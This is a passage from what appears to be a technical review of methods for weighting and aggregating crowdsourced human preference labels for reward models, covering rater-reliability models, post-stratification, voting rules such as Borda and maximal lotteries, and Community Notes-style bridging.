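| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The Crowd-BT rater gets even obvious comparisons wrong one time in five, as would someone who tossed a coin on 40% of them without reading. This better describes a volunteer who clicks just to reveal the models' names. The Boltzmann rater is closer to a conscientious beginner, who reads everything and rarely gets an obvious comparison wrong but has trouble judging small differences.

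Unlike plain Bradley-Terry, the Boltzmann form doesn't fix the scale of the scores. Its predictions depend only on the product of β and the score gap, so β = 1 with a gap of 2 gives the same prediction as β = 0.5 with a gap of 4. Doubling every score and halving every β therefore changes no predictions. The usual fix is to shift the scores so that they average zero, divide them by their root mean square, and multiply every β by that same number. β then measures a rater's reliability relative to others in the same project, so β values from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

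Reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the predictions unchanged. An analyst therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong, and has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

### What BoRaEM gained on faces and reading passages

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the Boltzmann form with an algorithm called BoRaEM. Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, it alternates. It holds the raters' reliabilities fixed while it solves for the scores, then holds the scores fixed while it updates the reliabilities. The logistic curve makes both steps awkward, so BoRaEM temporarily replaces it with a quadratic for each comparison, whose curvature is

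κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z), where z = β_s (r_chosen − r_rejected).

Each rater's reliability then has a simple formula. If d is the current score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, negative when the rater chose the lower-scoring one, then

β_s = ½ Σd / (Σκd² + 1).

The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior that pulls β towards zero for raters with little data. Suppose every gap is 2 and a rater picks the higher-scoring answer 80% of the time. With unlimited data, β would settle at 0.69. With the prior, it is about 0.54 after five comparisons and 0.68 after 100.

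Shejole and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces looked older, making 250,249 comparisons in total. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read, making 11,763 comparisons. The table shows how often each method put a pair of items in the right order.

| Method | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
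| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gain on faces is tiny. The dataset's creators had already removed people who failed gold items with large age differences, and each face appears in about 55 comparisons, so much of the remaining random error averages out. On the passages the gain is between 1.5 and 2 points, and the older Crowd-BT does better than BoRaEM. BoRaEM has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 7 seconds on the face data while Crowd-BT takes 138.

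Large differences appeared only when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, who clicked at random, always chose one side, or deliberately reversed their answers. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, plain Bradley-Terry lost much of its accuracy on faces, while BoRaEM and other models of the same form held up best. A volunteer project that has already dealt with bots and obvious spam should expect differences closer to those in the table.

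Estimating reliability from little data can make results worse. In simulations with 100 items, 500 raters and no malicious raters, plain Bradley-Terry did better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when comparisons were scarce, because the other two had to estimate 500 extra numbers. Each BoRaEM update is mathematically guaranteed to land near the method's best solution, but the proof requires the number of comparisons to grow with the number of raters times the number of items. For the face dataset, that product is about 37 million, roughly 150 times the number of comparisons available.

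These tests also differ somewhat from reward modelling. BoRaEM learns one score for each item on a fixed list, and each passage appeared in about 50 comparisons, whereas a language model's answer usually appears in one. To use the method for reward modelling, a developer would have to replace the list of scores with a reward model that reads the text, which Shejole and colleagues leave largely to future work. Both test tasks also have true answers, since the people pictured have known ages and the passages have standard reading levels.

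### How a careful minority comes to look careless

On questions without a true answer, these models measure agreement with the majority rather than reliability. Suppose two groups of raters agree on 70% of comparisons and hold opposite preferences on the other 30%. The models' estimated answer will be the larger group's on nearly every comparison. A member of the smaller group who reads everything and always answers honestly will match that estimate about 70% of the time.

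Her vote gets a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, while the vote of a member of the larger group who matches 95% of the time gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Her vote counts 29% as much as his, even on comparisons where the groups agree and she is as careful as he is. The model assigns her the same reliability as someone from the larger group who chooses at random on 60% of comparisons.

When seven members of the larger group choose A and three of the smaller group choose B, the weights add up to 20.6 for A and 2.5 for B. Dawid and Skene's model converts that difference into odds of about 70 million to one that A is the right answer, even though three of the ten raters sincerely preferred B.

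Repeating the procedure further disadvantages the smaller group. If that group supplies 20% of the raters and each comparison gets five labels, a simple majority vote on the divisive items would go its way about 6% of the time, when chance puts three or more of its members among the five. Under the new weights, two votes from the larger group outweigh three from the smaller one, so the smaller group needs at least four of the five raters, which happens 0.7% of the time. Its members then match even fewer of the estimated answers.

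It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the smaller group is mistaken or just has different preferences. As with agreement filters, it is safer to estimate reliability only on factual items.

### A separate answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each item has one answer for each group of raters, rather than a single answer for everyone. When raters pay attention, they give their own group's answer. Otherwise, they label from a personal spam pattern, as in MACE. Disagreeing with the larger group would not lower the minority rater's estimated reliability in the example above, because the model compares her with her own group.

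Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated labels for which they knew the truth. They created 150 raters, split 80:20 into two groups, and 500 items with two possible labels and five raters each. They varied how often the groups disagreed, from never to always, and the average rate of spam, from zero to 25%. Across these settings, NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's carefulness had an average correlation of 0.81 with the truth, against 0.58 for MACE. As disagreement rose, the older models recovered fewer of the smaller group's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them and did nearly as well as before on the larger group's answers.

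The correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups, but this doesn't rule out MACE scoring minority raters too low. If a model took 25 points off every minority rater's score, their order and the correlation within the group would stay the same. To look for this problem, a project should compare the groups' average scores.

NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. With 10% spam and disagreement on a fifth of the items, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the answers of a group that made up 30% of raters. When the group made up only 10% of raters, NUTMEG needed more than 15 labels per item. Five labels per item in the first case and fifteen in the second both give an average of about 1.5 labels from the smaller group, and leave around a fifth of items with none. Filling those gaps by asking more people at random takes many extra labels, so a project would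 do better to send each item to a few members of the smaller group. NUTMEG also tends to overestimate disagreement when the groups almost always agree, and underestimate it when they almost always differ.

NUTMEG also needs each rater's group as an input. Volunteer sites such as compar:IA don't collect this information, and raters' preferences may not divide along the categories on a form. If 30% of men and 30% of women prefer blunt comments on poems, the estimated answer for both groups is the warm comment, and everyone who likes bluntness still looks careless. Raj tested whether six recorded characteristics of PRISM's raters were related to how they used the rating scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained under 2% of the variation in one of two measures. Grouping raters by how they vote might work better, but Ivey and colleagues have not tested that with NUTMEG.

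Results on real labels were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of how polite or offensive texts were, with raters grouped by age, gender, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's spread of opinion better than those trained on raw labels, majority votes or MACE's labels. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. They attribute this to disagreements unrelated to raters' groups, such as whether a swear word spoils a kind remark.

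### Modelling a bias that the project can name

Crowd-BT treats a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer as random. Its estimate of η for that rater settles near 0.5, where the rater's labels have no effect on the scores. This is appropriate for someone who never reads the answers, but many people default to the left-hand answer only when they are tired or unsure.

FactorBT, from Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, can recover something from such a rater. It assumes that each person judges the content with some probability g, and otherwise follows an irrelevant feature that the project has recorded:

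P(rater prefers A to B) = g σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − g) σ(c·x).

Here x is 1 if A has the feature (such as being on the left), −1 if B has it, and 0 if neither or both do, and c is how strongly this rater responds to it. Suppose a rater judges 80% of comparisons on content and would choose A in 70% of those. In the other 20%, she clicks the left option 90% of the time. Overall, she picks A 74% of the time when it is on the left and 58% when it is on the right. FactorBT can use that difference to estimate her bias toward the left and keep the rest of the information in her votes. Arena's added term for left-hand votes corrects for the average bias across raters, whereas FactorBT estimates a separate bias for each rater.

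Bugakova and colleagues report that their model produces more accurate rankings than earlier models on real crowdsourced data. Shejole and colleagues tested the model and found that it scored 79.16% on faces and 69.47% on passages, close to the scores of the other reliability models.

BARP, a model from 2024, handles raters who favour one kind of item. It adds a personal bonus θ to every item in a chosen category:

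P(rater s prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + θ_s (a − b)),

where a is 1 if A belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't, and b says the same for B. If two answers have equal scores and only A is a bulleted list, a rater with θ = 0.41 chooses A 60% of the time. When both are lists, the bonus cancels. BARP has no measure of carelessness, and in Shejole and colleagues' tests it barely improved on plain Bradley-Terry (79.08% and 68.19%) and fell away with it when they added spammers.

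BARP's formula can't detect a bias that all raters share. Adding half a point to the score of every bulleted list and subtracting half a point from every rater's θ leaves all the predictions the same. The model can show that one volunteer likes lists more than another does, but it can't separate a shared taste for lists from lists being better. Position bias is easier to handle because the site can swap the two sides at random, whereas changing an answer's length requires rewriting it.

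Both methods also need somebody to declare a feature irrelevant. That is safe for screen position, but if the feature were a comment's warmth, θ would measure a sincere preference and the model would subtract it as bias.

### Raters with only a few labels

PEBS, which Raj built for scores from 0 to 100, estimates two numbers for each rater. The offset says how generous the person is overall, and the slope says how many points they add for each unit of the reward model's score. Estimating both from a handful of ratings gives erratic results, so PEBS mixes each person's own estimate with the average for everyone. The weight on the person's own estimate is

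ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much raters really vary and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Suppose offsets vary between people by about 10 points (a standard deviation) and single ratings are noisy by about 20. After four ratings V is 20²/4 = 100, the same as τ², so ω is one half. A rater who seems 12 points more generous than average counts as 6 points more generous. After 16 ratings ω rises to 0.8.

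On 1,394 of PRISM's raters, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Fitting each rater separately without the mixing reduced it by 7.02%. PEBS did worse than a single calibration for everyone at around three ratings per person and began to do better at five. Separate fits needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single calibration.

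Much less of this carries over to preference labels. A generous rater adds the same amount to both answers, so the offset cancels when the two are compared. Only the slope remains, and it plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann form. Correcting slopes alone reduced the error by just 0.74%. PEBS left the share of pairs it ordered correctly unchanged at 68.34%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which answer comes first. It improved the fit of the predicted probabilities by 5.7%, but nearly all of that came from a minority of unusual raters. On MultiPref, which contains preference labels, Raj's formula predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%.

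The mixing pulls the estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the average. Raj warns that if those people come mostly from underrepresented groups, the method will shrink the differences that a project may care about most, and recommends checking minority raters separately.

### Reliability scores in language-model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model directly to preference labels, with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. A rater's reliability is their average accuracy across the three answers. The method drops comparisons whose estimated answer is a tie and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable raters agree. In the simplest setting, with equally reliable raters, a 3–2 vote gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous one.

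They tested it on MultiPref, where 227 people labelled 10,461 comparisons for helpfulness. Ordinary direct preference optimisation on these labels raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 36.9% to 43.7%. With the reliability method, it reached 46.6%. The same change lowered a Qwen model's win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, though other training methods and benchmarks mostly showed gains, some large.

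Most of the Llama gain came from the re-estimated answers, which gave 45.4% without the weights. Discarding the comparisons on which raters had said they were least confident gave 45.2%, so on this benchmark the reliability estimates alone did little better than relying on raters' stated confidence.

Averaging the labels produced ties in 12% of MultiPref's comparisons, while the reliability model produced ties in 29%. Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous cases that would have interfered with training. Some may instead be divisive items on which raters held firm and opposite views, and the method discards these too. Its benchmarks use AI judges to compare answers, so they can't show whether anyone's preferences were lost. Huang and colleagues describe the estimated preference as a summary of conflicting labels, not the one objectively correct answer, but the calculation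 still gives less weight to raters who differ from it.

A few MultiPref raters scored below 0.4, when guessing among three answers would give 0.33. Most of them had labelled very few comparisons, so a project that removed its lowest scorers would mostly have removed newcomers. Huang and colleagues also ran the method on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, by treating the first label on every comparison as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on. The six resulting scores ran from 0.48 to 0.70, but each may mix many people's labels, so they can't be used to judge any individual rater.

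### Unpaid users and two unequal models

Inside a chatbot, users write their own prompts and nobody else labels the same comparison. Cai and Li get round this by having a stronger and a weaker model write the two answers. If careful readers prefer the stronger model a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η (0 for a coin-tosser, 1 for a careful reader) should pick it with probability

½ + η (μ − ½).

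The method uses only a count of how often each user picked the stronger model. A team can estimate μ by having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. The same reward model made every user's careful choices. They kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained a language model on those users' labels. When μ was 74%, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained model from 60% to 64%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which a real project could not know, raised it to 67%. When the two answers came from the same model, μ was 50% and filtering by the estimates did not raise the win rate.

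Screening users on fewer than 50 labels each leads to more errors. If fully attentive users pick the stronger model 74% of the time (μ = 74%), a project that accepts everyone who picks it at least 31 times out of 50 would accept about 6% of users who choose at random and reject about 2% of fully attentive users. With 26 labels and a cut-off of 17, those errors rise to about 8% and 11%.

Public comparison sites already pair different models, so the method would be easy to try there. But it assumes that every careful user prefers the stronger model equally often, so the minority problem returns. Someone who reads closely and likes the weaker model's shorter answers might pick the stronger one only 60% of the time, and the formula would put her attentiveness at 0.42. Cai and Li acknowledge that you can't tell from the labels whether someone is careful with a mild preference or careless with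 a strong one, and suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

### How many labels a score needs

Of these methods, PEBS has a measured minimum. For the rest, the best guide is how many labels each rater gave in the tests.

| Method | What it assumes about raters | Labels per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Each has fixed error rates around one right answer | No set minimum; scores were unstable for people with few labels |
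| Crowd-BT | Each reverses a fixed share of choices | About 19 on passages, 61 on faces |
| BoRaEM | All share one ranking but see it more or less sharply | About 19 on passages, 61 on faces |
| FactorBT | Each sometimes ignores content and follows a recorded feature | About 19 on passages, 61 on faces |
| BARP | Each adds a personal bonus to one kind of item | About 19 on passages, 61 on faces |
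| NUTMEG | Attentive members of a group all give the same answer | About 17, simulated |
| PEBS | All share one scale, which each person stretches and shifts | At least 5 ratings |
| Cai and Li's method | All attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often | 50, simulated |

In the invented project, the 950 casual volunteers have about 26 labels each. Even if the right answers were known, a measured accuracy of 80% would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, and the uncertainty is larger when a model also has to infer the answers. With 26 labels, a model can detect someone who clicks at random, but it can't reliably rank ordinary volunteers. For the fifty enthusiasts, who have 500 labels each, the uncertainty with known answers is under 2 points.

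The enthusiasts' scores are precise, but they may not measure reliability, because those fifty people supply half the labels used to estimate the answers. Suppose they all prefer A on some set of comparisons, and only 40% of the other volunteers do. A then gets 70% of the labels, even though 57% of all the volunteers prefer B. A latent rater model would treat A as the answer, rate the enthusiasts as highly reliable, and give most of the volunteers lower scores for disagreeing. Limiting how many enthusiasts label any one comparison would prevent this, as long as the project does it before estimating reliability.

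## Weighting and combining raters who disagree

Even after a project removes the spam and only careful, sincere labels remain, it has to decide how much weight to give each rater and how to combine conflicting preferences into one reward. Reliability weights don't help with this on value-laden items, because on those items they mostly measure agreement with the majority.

### Counting people instead of clicks

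In the invented project, fifty enthusiasts give 500 labels each and the other 950 volunteers give about 26 each. The effective number of raters is the number of equally weighted raters who would carry as much information as this unequal crowd. It equals

(Σn)² / Σn²,

where n is the number of labels each person gave. Here that is 50,000² divided by about 13.2 million, or roughly 190.

The effective number of raters matters whenever people's preferences stay the same across comparisons. Suppose 60% of people always prefer warm comments on poems, and the rest always prefer blunt ones. An analyst who treats the 50,000 labels as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.2 percentage points for that 60%. With 190 effective raters, the standard error is about 3.6 points, 16 times as large.

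A cap of 50 labels per person raises the effective number to about 966, but it discards 22,500 labels, or 45% of the total. The project could instead keep every label and multiply the training loss on the enthusiasts' labels by 0.1, which gives each enthusiast the same total weight as the cap does. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the weights of individual labels.

| Treatment | Enthusiasts' share of the weight | Effective raters | Effective labels |
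|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 50% | 190 | 50,000 |
| Cap of 50 labels per person | 9% | 966 | 27,500 |
| Enthusiasts' labels at one-tenth weight | 9% | 966 | 29,950 |
| Equal total weight per person | 5% | 1,000 | 27,620 |

By this measure, downweighting preserves only slightly more information than the cap. Its main advantage is that it covers more comparisons, since some may have been labeled only by an enthusiast and a cap would drop many of those. A cap is easier to explain to volunteers and works with any training code. A project that uses one should keep a random 50 labels from each person, because the earliest 50 would reflect only how people chose as beginners.

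Capping or downweighting changes the result when the enthusiasts differ from everyone else. In the earlier example, where all fifty prefer A and most other volunteers prefer B, either method cuts A's share of the vote from 70% to 45% and moves the score gap from 0.85 in A's favour to 0.18 in B's. The enthusiasts lose influence despite having done the most work, and some may resent it. The project can still invite them to label factual items, where practice may help and population shares don't matter.

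Limiting each person to one vote per item still leaves heavy contributors with more influence over the dataset as a whole. In OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues had several people independently rank each set of replies. A heavy contributor had no extra say over any one set, but ranked far more sets than a casual visitor. A site such as compar:IA, which can't reliably recognise returning visitors, can't enforce a per-person limit at all.

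### Matching a population

A cap limits each individual's influence but does little to correct the mix of groups the raters come from. Post-stratification corrects the mix by reweighting labels so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a chosen population. Suppose men supply 80% of the labels and prefer A 70% of the time, while women prefer A 40% of the time. A gets 64% of the raw labels. If the chosen population is half women, each woman's label gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each man's gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A's share falls to 55%, and its lead in score falls from 0.58 to 0.20.

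Unequal weights reduce precision. With these weights, the formula for the effective number gives 1 / (0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5²) = 0.64, so 100 labels carry as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. If all fifty enthusiasts were men, women would supply only 10.5% of the labels, and 100 labels would carry as much information as about 38 equally weighted ones. Capping before reweighting raises the effective number of raters here from about 350 to about 635.

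Reweighting raters also reweights the questions they ask. If the women in a project ask more about health and the men ask more about programming, raising the weight of women's labels shifts the reward model's training towards health. If the developer doesn't want that shift, the project can compute the weights separately within each topic, provided both groups have enough labels there.

Weighting on several traits at once quickly leaves too few volunteers in some groups. Some of the 1,170 combinations of gender, age, education and region counted earlier would contain one volunteer, whose labels would have to represent thousands of people. Multilevel regression with post-stratification addresses this by first using a statistical model to estimate each group's preference, pulling the estimates for small groups towards the overall average as PEBS does for individual raters. The analyst then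 averages those estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

Suppose 60% of people overall prefer A, and groups typically differ from that by about 10 percentage points. If only one of the six volunteers in a group prefers A, the model would pull its estimate of the group's preference toward the overall rate, to about 51%, because the group is so small. If 100 of 600 volunteers had preferred A, the estimate would be about 18%. This pull prevents six people from changing the result too much, but it also hides most of a small group's dissent, which may be real.

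Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used this approach in HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 language models. All three work at Prolific, the site that recruited the participants. They paid 23,404 people in the US and the UK to talk with two unnamed models at once and say which was better. Each model has a baseline skill θ plus adjustments u for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics:

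skill for this rater = θ + (u_age + u_ethnicity + u_politics) / √3.

Dividing by √3 keeps the three combined adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. To get a model's skill for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues replaced each rater's own adjustments with averages weighted by census shares.

For example, suppose a model has a baseline skill of 0.50, with age adjustments of +0.3 for people under 35, zero for people aged 35 to 54 and −0.3 for people aged 55 or over. On a volunteer site where those groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of visitors, its average skill would be 0.725. In a population split 28%, 32% and 40%, it would be 0.464.

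Model rankings in HUMAINE varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the same age groups in the UK, it came second and tenth. A comparison site with mostly young visitors could therefore produce a misleading ranking even if every visitor voted carefully.

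HUMAINE leaves out gender and education, so its census weights can't correct for either. It adds each group's adjustment separately, so it can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Black conservatives. Balance is hard to achieve even with paid recruitment. In the subset of HUMAINE votes that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* analysed, the largest ethnic group had 14,266 votes and the smallest had 1,392. HUMAINE also scores a fixed list of models. A reward model has to score new text, so it would need to learn how each group's adjustment depends on what an answer contains.

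### What no weight repairs

If nobody over 75 took part, there are no labels from that group to reweight. A multilevel model will still estimate the group's preferences, but only from other raters' preferences and the analyst's assumptions about age.

Weighting can also make an estimate worse if volunteers differ from the rest of their own group. Suppose the men in the 80:20 example are typical of men, but the women who volunteer prefer A 40% of the time, while women in general prefer it 60% of the time. The true figure for the population is 65%. The raw labels give 64%, which is close only by luck, and post-stratification moves the estimate to 55%. The project can't detect this from its own data. It would need a small random sample of people who didn't volunteer to compare with volunteers of the same age and gender.

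This risk is greatest where people volunteer because the subject interests them. Women who join a project promoted on machine-learning channels may have more in common with the men there than with other women. Weighting by gender would then make the data look balanced without removing the bias towards technical users.

### Using demographics to predict accuracy

Citizen science researchers have also weighted volunteers' answers by background, for a different purpose. De Lellis, Nakayama and Porfiri (2019), in *Using demographics toward efficient data classification in citizen science*, reanalysed data from 88 people who viewed 31 photographs of a polluted Brooklyn canal and had five seconds to say whether the object in each was an environmental threat. The researchers already knew the right answers. They grouped volunteers by education or by interest in the environment, and used the answers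 from 45 of them to estimate how often each group gave each response. They then used those rates to update the probability of a threat after each vote from the other 43.

Over many random splits of the volunteers, this beat a majority vote in at least 73% of trials, and in up to 93% when the volunteers were grouped by interest. Grouping them by both interest and education lowered accuracy, because 45 people were too few to fill fifteen groups. Volunteers' interest and education had close to zero correlation with their accuracy.

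It isn't clear how much of the gain came from demographics. By the study's counts, only 928 of the 2,306 definite answers were right, or 40%, which is worse than guessing. A method that learned the crowd's usual mistakes from known answers could beat a majority vote without using volunteers' backgrounds. De Lellis and colleagues didn't test a version that put all volunteers in one group, so their comparison can't separate the effect of demographics from the effect of correcting those mistakes.

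Weighting raters by accuracy can conflict with weighting them to represent a population. About 81% of the canal volunteers had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14% of the US population. If the volunteers with these degrees had been the most accurate, De Lellis and colleagues' method would have given their answers extra influence. Post-stratification to the US population, by contrast, would have cut the weight of each of their labels to about a sixth. Accuracy is the better basis for weighting judgements about whether an object is a threat. But if raters were judging how bluntly a chatbot should criticise a poem, De Lellis and colleagues' method would favour whichever group agreed most with the person who wrote the answer key.

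### Two rules, two winners

Even a representative crowd may disagree about how to rank several answers. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

OpenAssistant combined rankings using the economist Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs voting rule. The rule takes pairwise results from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with earlier ones. If all raters prefer B to C, and A beats both B and C by 60:40, the rule accepts B over C first, then both of A's wins, giving the order A, B, C. The merged list keeps only this order, so a reward model trained on it gets no information about which preferences were unanimous and which were 60:40.

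A pooled Bradley-Terry model, fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair, ranks B first. It scores B 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C, and predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, although only 40% do. The model gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others. A averages 60%, B 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), and C 20%.

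Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this always happens when pairs are evenly sampled, labels are unlimited and each answer can take any reward. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero, so the model's average predicted win rate for each answer equals the real average, which is the answer's Borda score. In the example, the model predicts that B wins 58% of the time against A and 82% against C, which averages to 70%, B's Borda score. An answer's predicted average always rises with its reward, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

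C affects the result even though it can't win. *Differential Voting* (2026) points out that the logistic loss follows the majority on a single pair, so without C the same volunteers would have put A first. Near-copies can also change the result. Suppose a language model writes B in four slightly different wordings, and raters split evenly between them. Three of each version's five comparisons are now draws with the other versions, so its average falls to 58%. A still averages 60% and moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind.

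Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that four copies together count about as much as one answer. The correction depends on a similarity measure that someone has to choose. That measure might rate two replies as near copies because they differ only in a religious phrase, even if the person reading them finds them very different.

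Some developers take the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this amounts to another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. A maximal lottery instead gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery on average.

The table compares these rules in the 60:40 example and in a case with a cycle, where 40% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B.

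| Rule | First in the 60:40 example | First in the cycle | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | A | A | A minority that ranks the winner last |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry (Borda) | B | B | A majority whose favourite divides people |
| Majority choice on each pair (Copeland) | A | Three-way tie | The minority on every pair, whether it is 1% or 49% |
| Maximal lottery | A | A 50%, C 30%, B 20% | The minority, unless there is a cycle |

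B is a reasonable choice in the 60:40 example because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Borda tends to pick this kind of compromise. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard criticism that Borda rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. That may be acceptable for a general-purpose assistant, but a poetry tool trained this way could produce poems that nobody likes very much.

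A larger reward model doesn't remove preference cycles. Dong and colleagues show that a model that can distinguish more answers fits individual preferences better, but the finer distinctions also produce more cycles, which no set of scores can match. On joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Maximal lotteries don't force a cycle into a single ranking. Developers can approximate them with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to at least tie with rival policies in pairwise votes, without using a scalar reward.

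Halpern and colleagues also report a worst-case guarantee for that approach. Suppose people's satisfaction with an answer runs from 0 to 1, and η measures how closely their choices follow it. In the worst case, the best answer gives more average satisfaction than the pooled Bradley-Terry winner by a factor that grows at least as fast as η and at most as fast as η². With Nash learning, the factor is about η/2 for large η, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can do better. Because these are worst-case factors, they are of little use for predicting the loss on a typical prompt.

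### What pairwise votes leave out

None of the rules in the table account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. If including the information raised satisfaction by 10 points for the poorest 20% of users and lowered it by 1 point for everyone else, average satisfaction would rise by 1.2 points, but the information would still lose the vote 80 to 20. Post-stratification wouldn't help if 20% is the group's true share.

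More informative questions could recover some of this. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can in theory be enough to tell an indifferent crowd from a divided one, under certain assumptions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) criticises standard methods for relying on binary comparisons. A volunteer site could ask people to rank three answers, as OpenAssistant did, and store each ranking under the person's ID, because splitting it into anonymous pairs would lose the links between that person's choices.

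Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the rule may also vote tactically. In the 60:40 example, the larger group prefers A, but the pooled model ranks B first. If everyone in that group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average drops from 70% to 40% and A wins. A spam filter would miss these raters because they read carefully and pass every attention test. They would gain nothing by lying under ranked pairs, which already ranks A first.

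The Borda proof assumes that every answer can take any score. In a real reward model, answers share parameters, and the model's ranking can contradict a unanimous vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction in which every voter prefers one answer to another that is almost identical, but a linear reward model ranks the two in the wrong order because comparisons between very different answers dominate the fit. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) produces a failure with one voter and three answers by limiting the size of the model's weights. Under that limit, the model fits the comparisons that reduce its loss most, at the expense of the others. Both cases are constructed, so they don't show how often such failures happen. A project can check for them by looking for near-unanimous comparisons that its reward model gets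 wrong.

### Rewarding agreement across camps

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking programme on X, tries to find text that people on opposing sides both value. Contributors write notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes help. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method when X was still Twitter. People call it bridging because it looks for notes with appeal across different groups of users. As *Community Notes by X* explains, the algorithm codes "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1, and models each rating as a sum of four terms:

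rating of note n by user u ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generously the user rates. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm learns from the ratings. Their product is positive when the user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for viewpoint, and it determines which notes the public sees.

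Suppose μ is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and each user's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Everyone on the plus side rates note X at 1, and everyone on the minus side rates it at 0. Both sides give note Y an average of 0.75. If 80% of raters are on the plus side, X has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.75. The model attributes X's ratings entirely to viewpoint, with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0. For Y, the fitted values are f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.25, so the model ranks Y above X.

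Bridging has corrected for a lopsided crowd without asking anyone about their politics, which makes it attractive to sites that collect no demographic data. But it needs people to rate many of the same items under a stable ID, with at least some raters from each side. It also learns whichever scale best explains the ratings. Among people who compare chatbots, that scale might reflect a taste for long answers rather than politics.

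To use the idea with preference labels, a developer could fit

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(i_A − i_B + f_u (f_A − f_B)),

and train the policy on i alone. The terms for general mood and generosity cancel because they add the same amount to both answers. Researchers have come close to this with the notes themselves. They had a language model combine existing notes into new drafts, then chose the draft that a model of past ratings predicted would appeal to people with different views. This selects finished text and doesn't train the language model, so it doesn't show how a policy would behave if training pushed it to raise the bridging score as far as possible.

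Such a policy might learn to avoid anything that one side dislikes. A true statement about who won an election would score as badly as note X if one side rejected it, so bridging is a poor rule for factual items. It can also fail people whose needs others don't share. If low-income students rate an answer about Pell Grants at 1 and everyone else rates it at 0.25, that answer gets i_n = 0.125 and ranks below a generic answer that everyone rates at 0.75.

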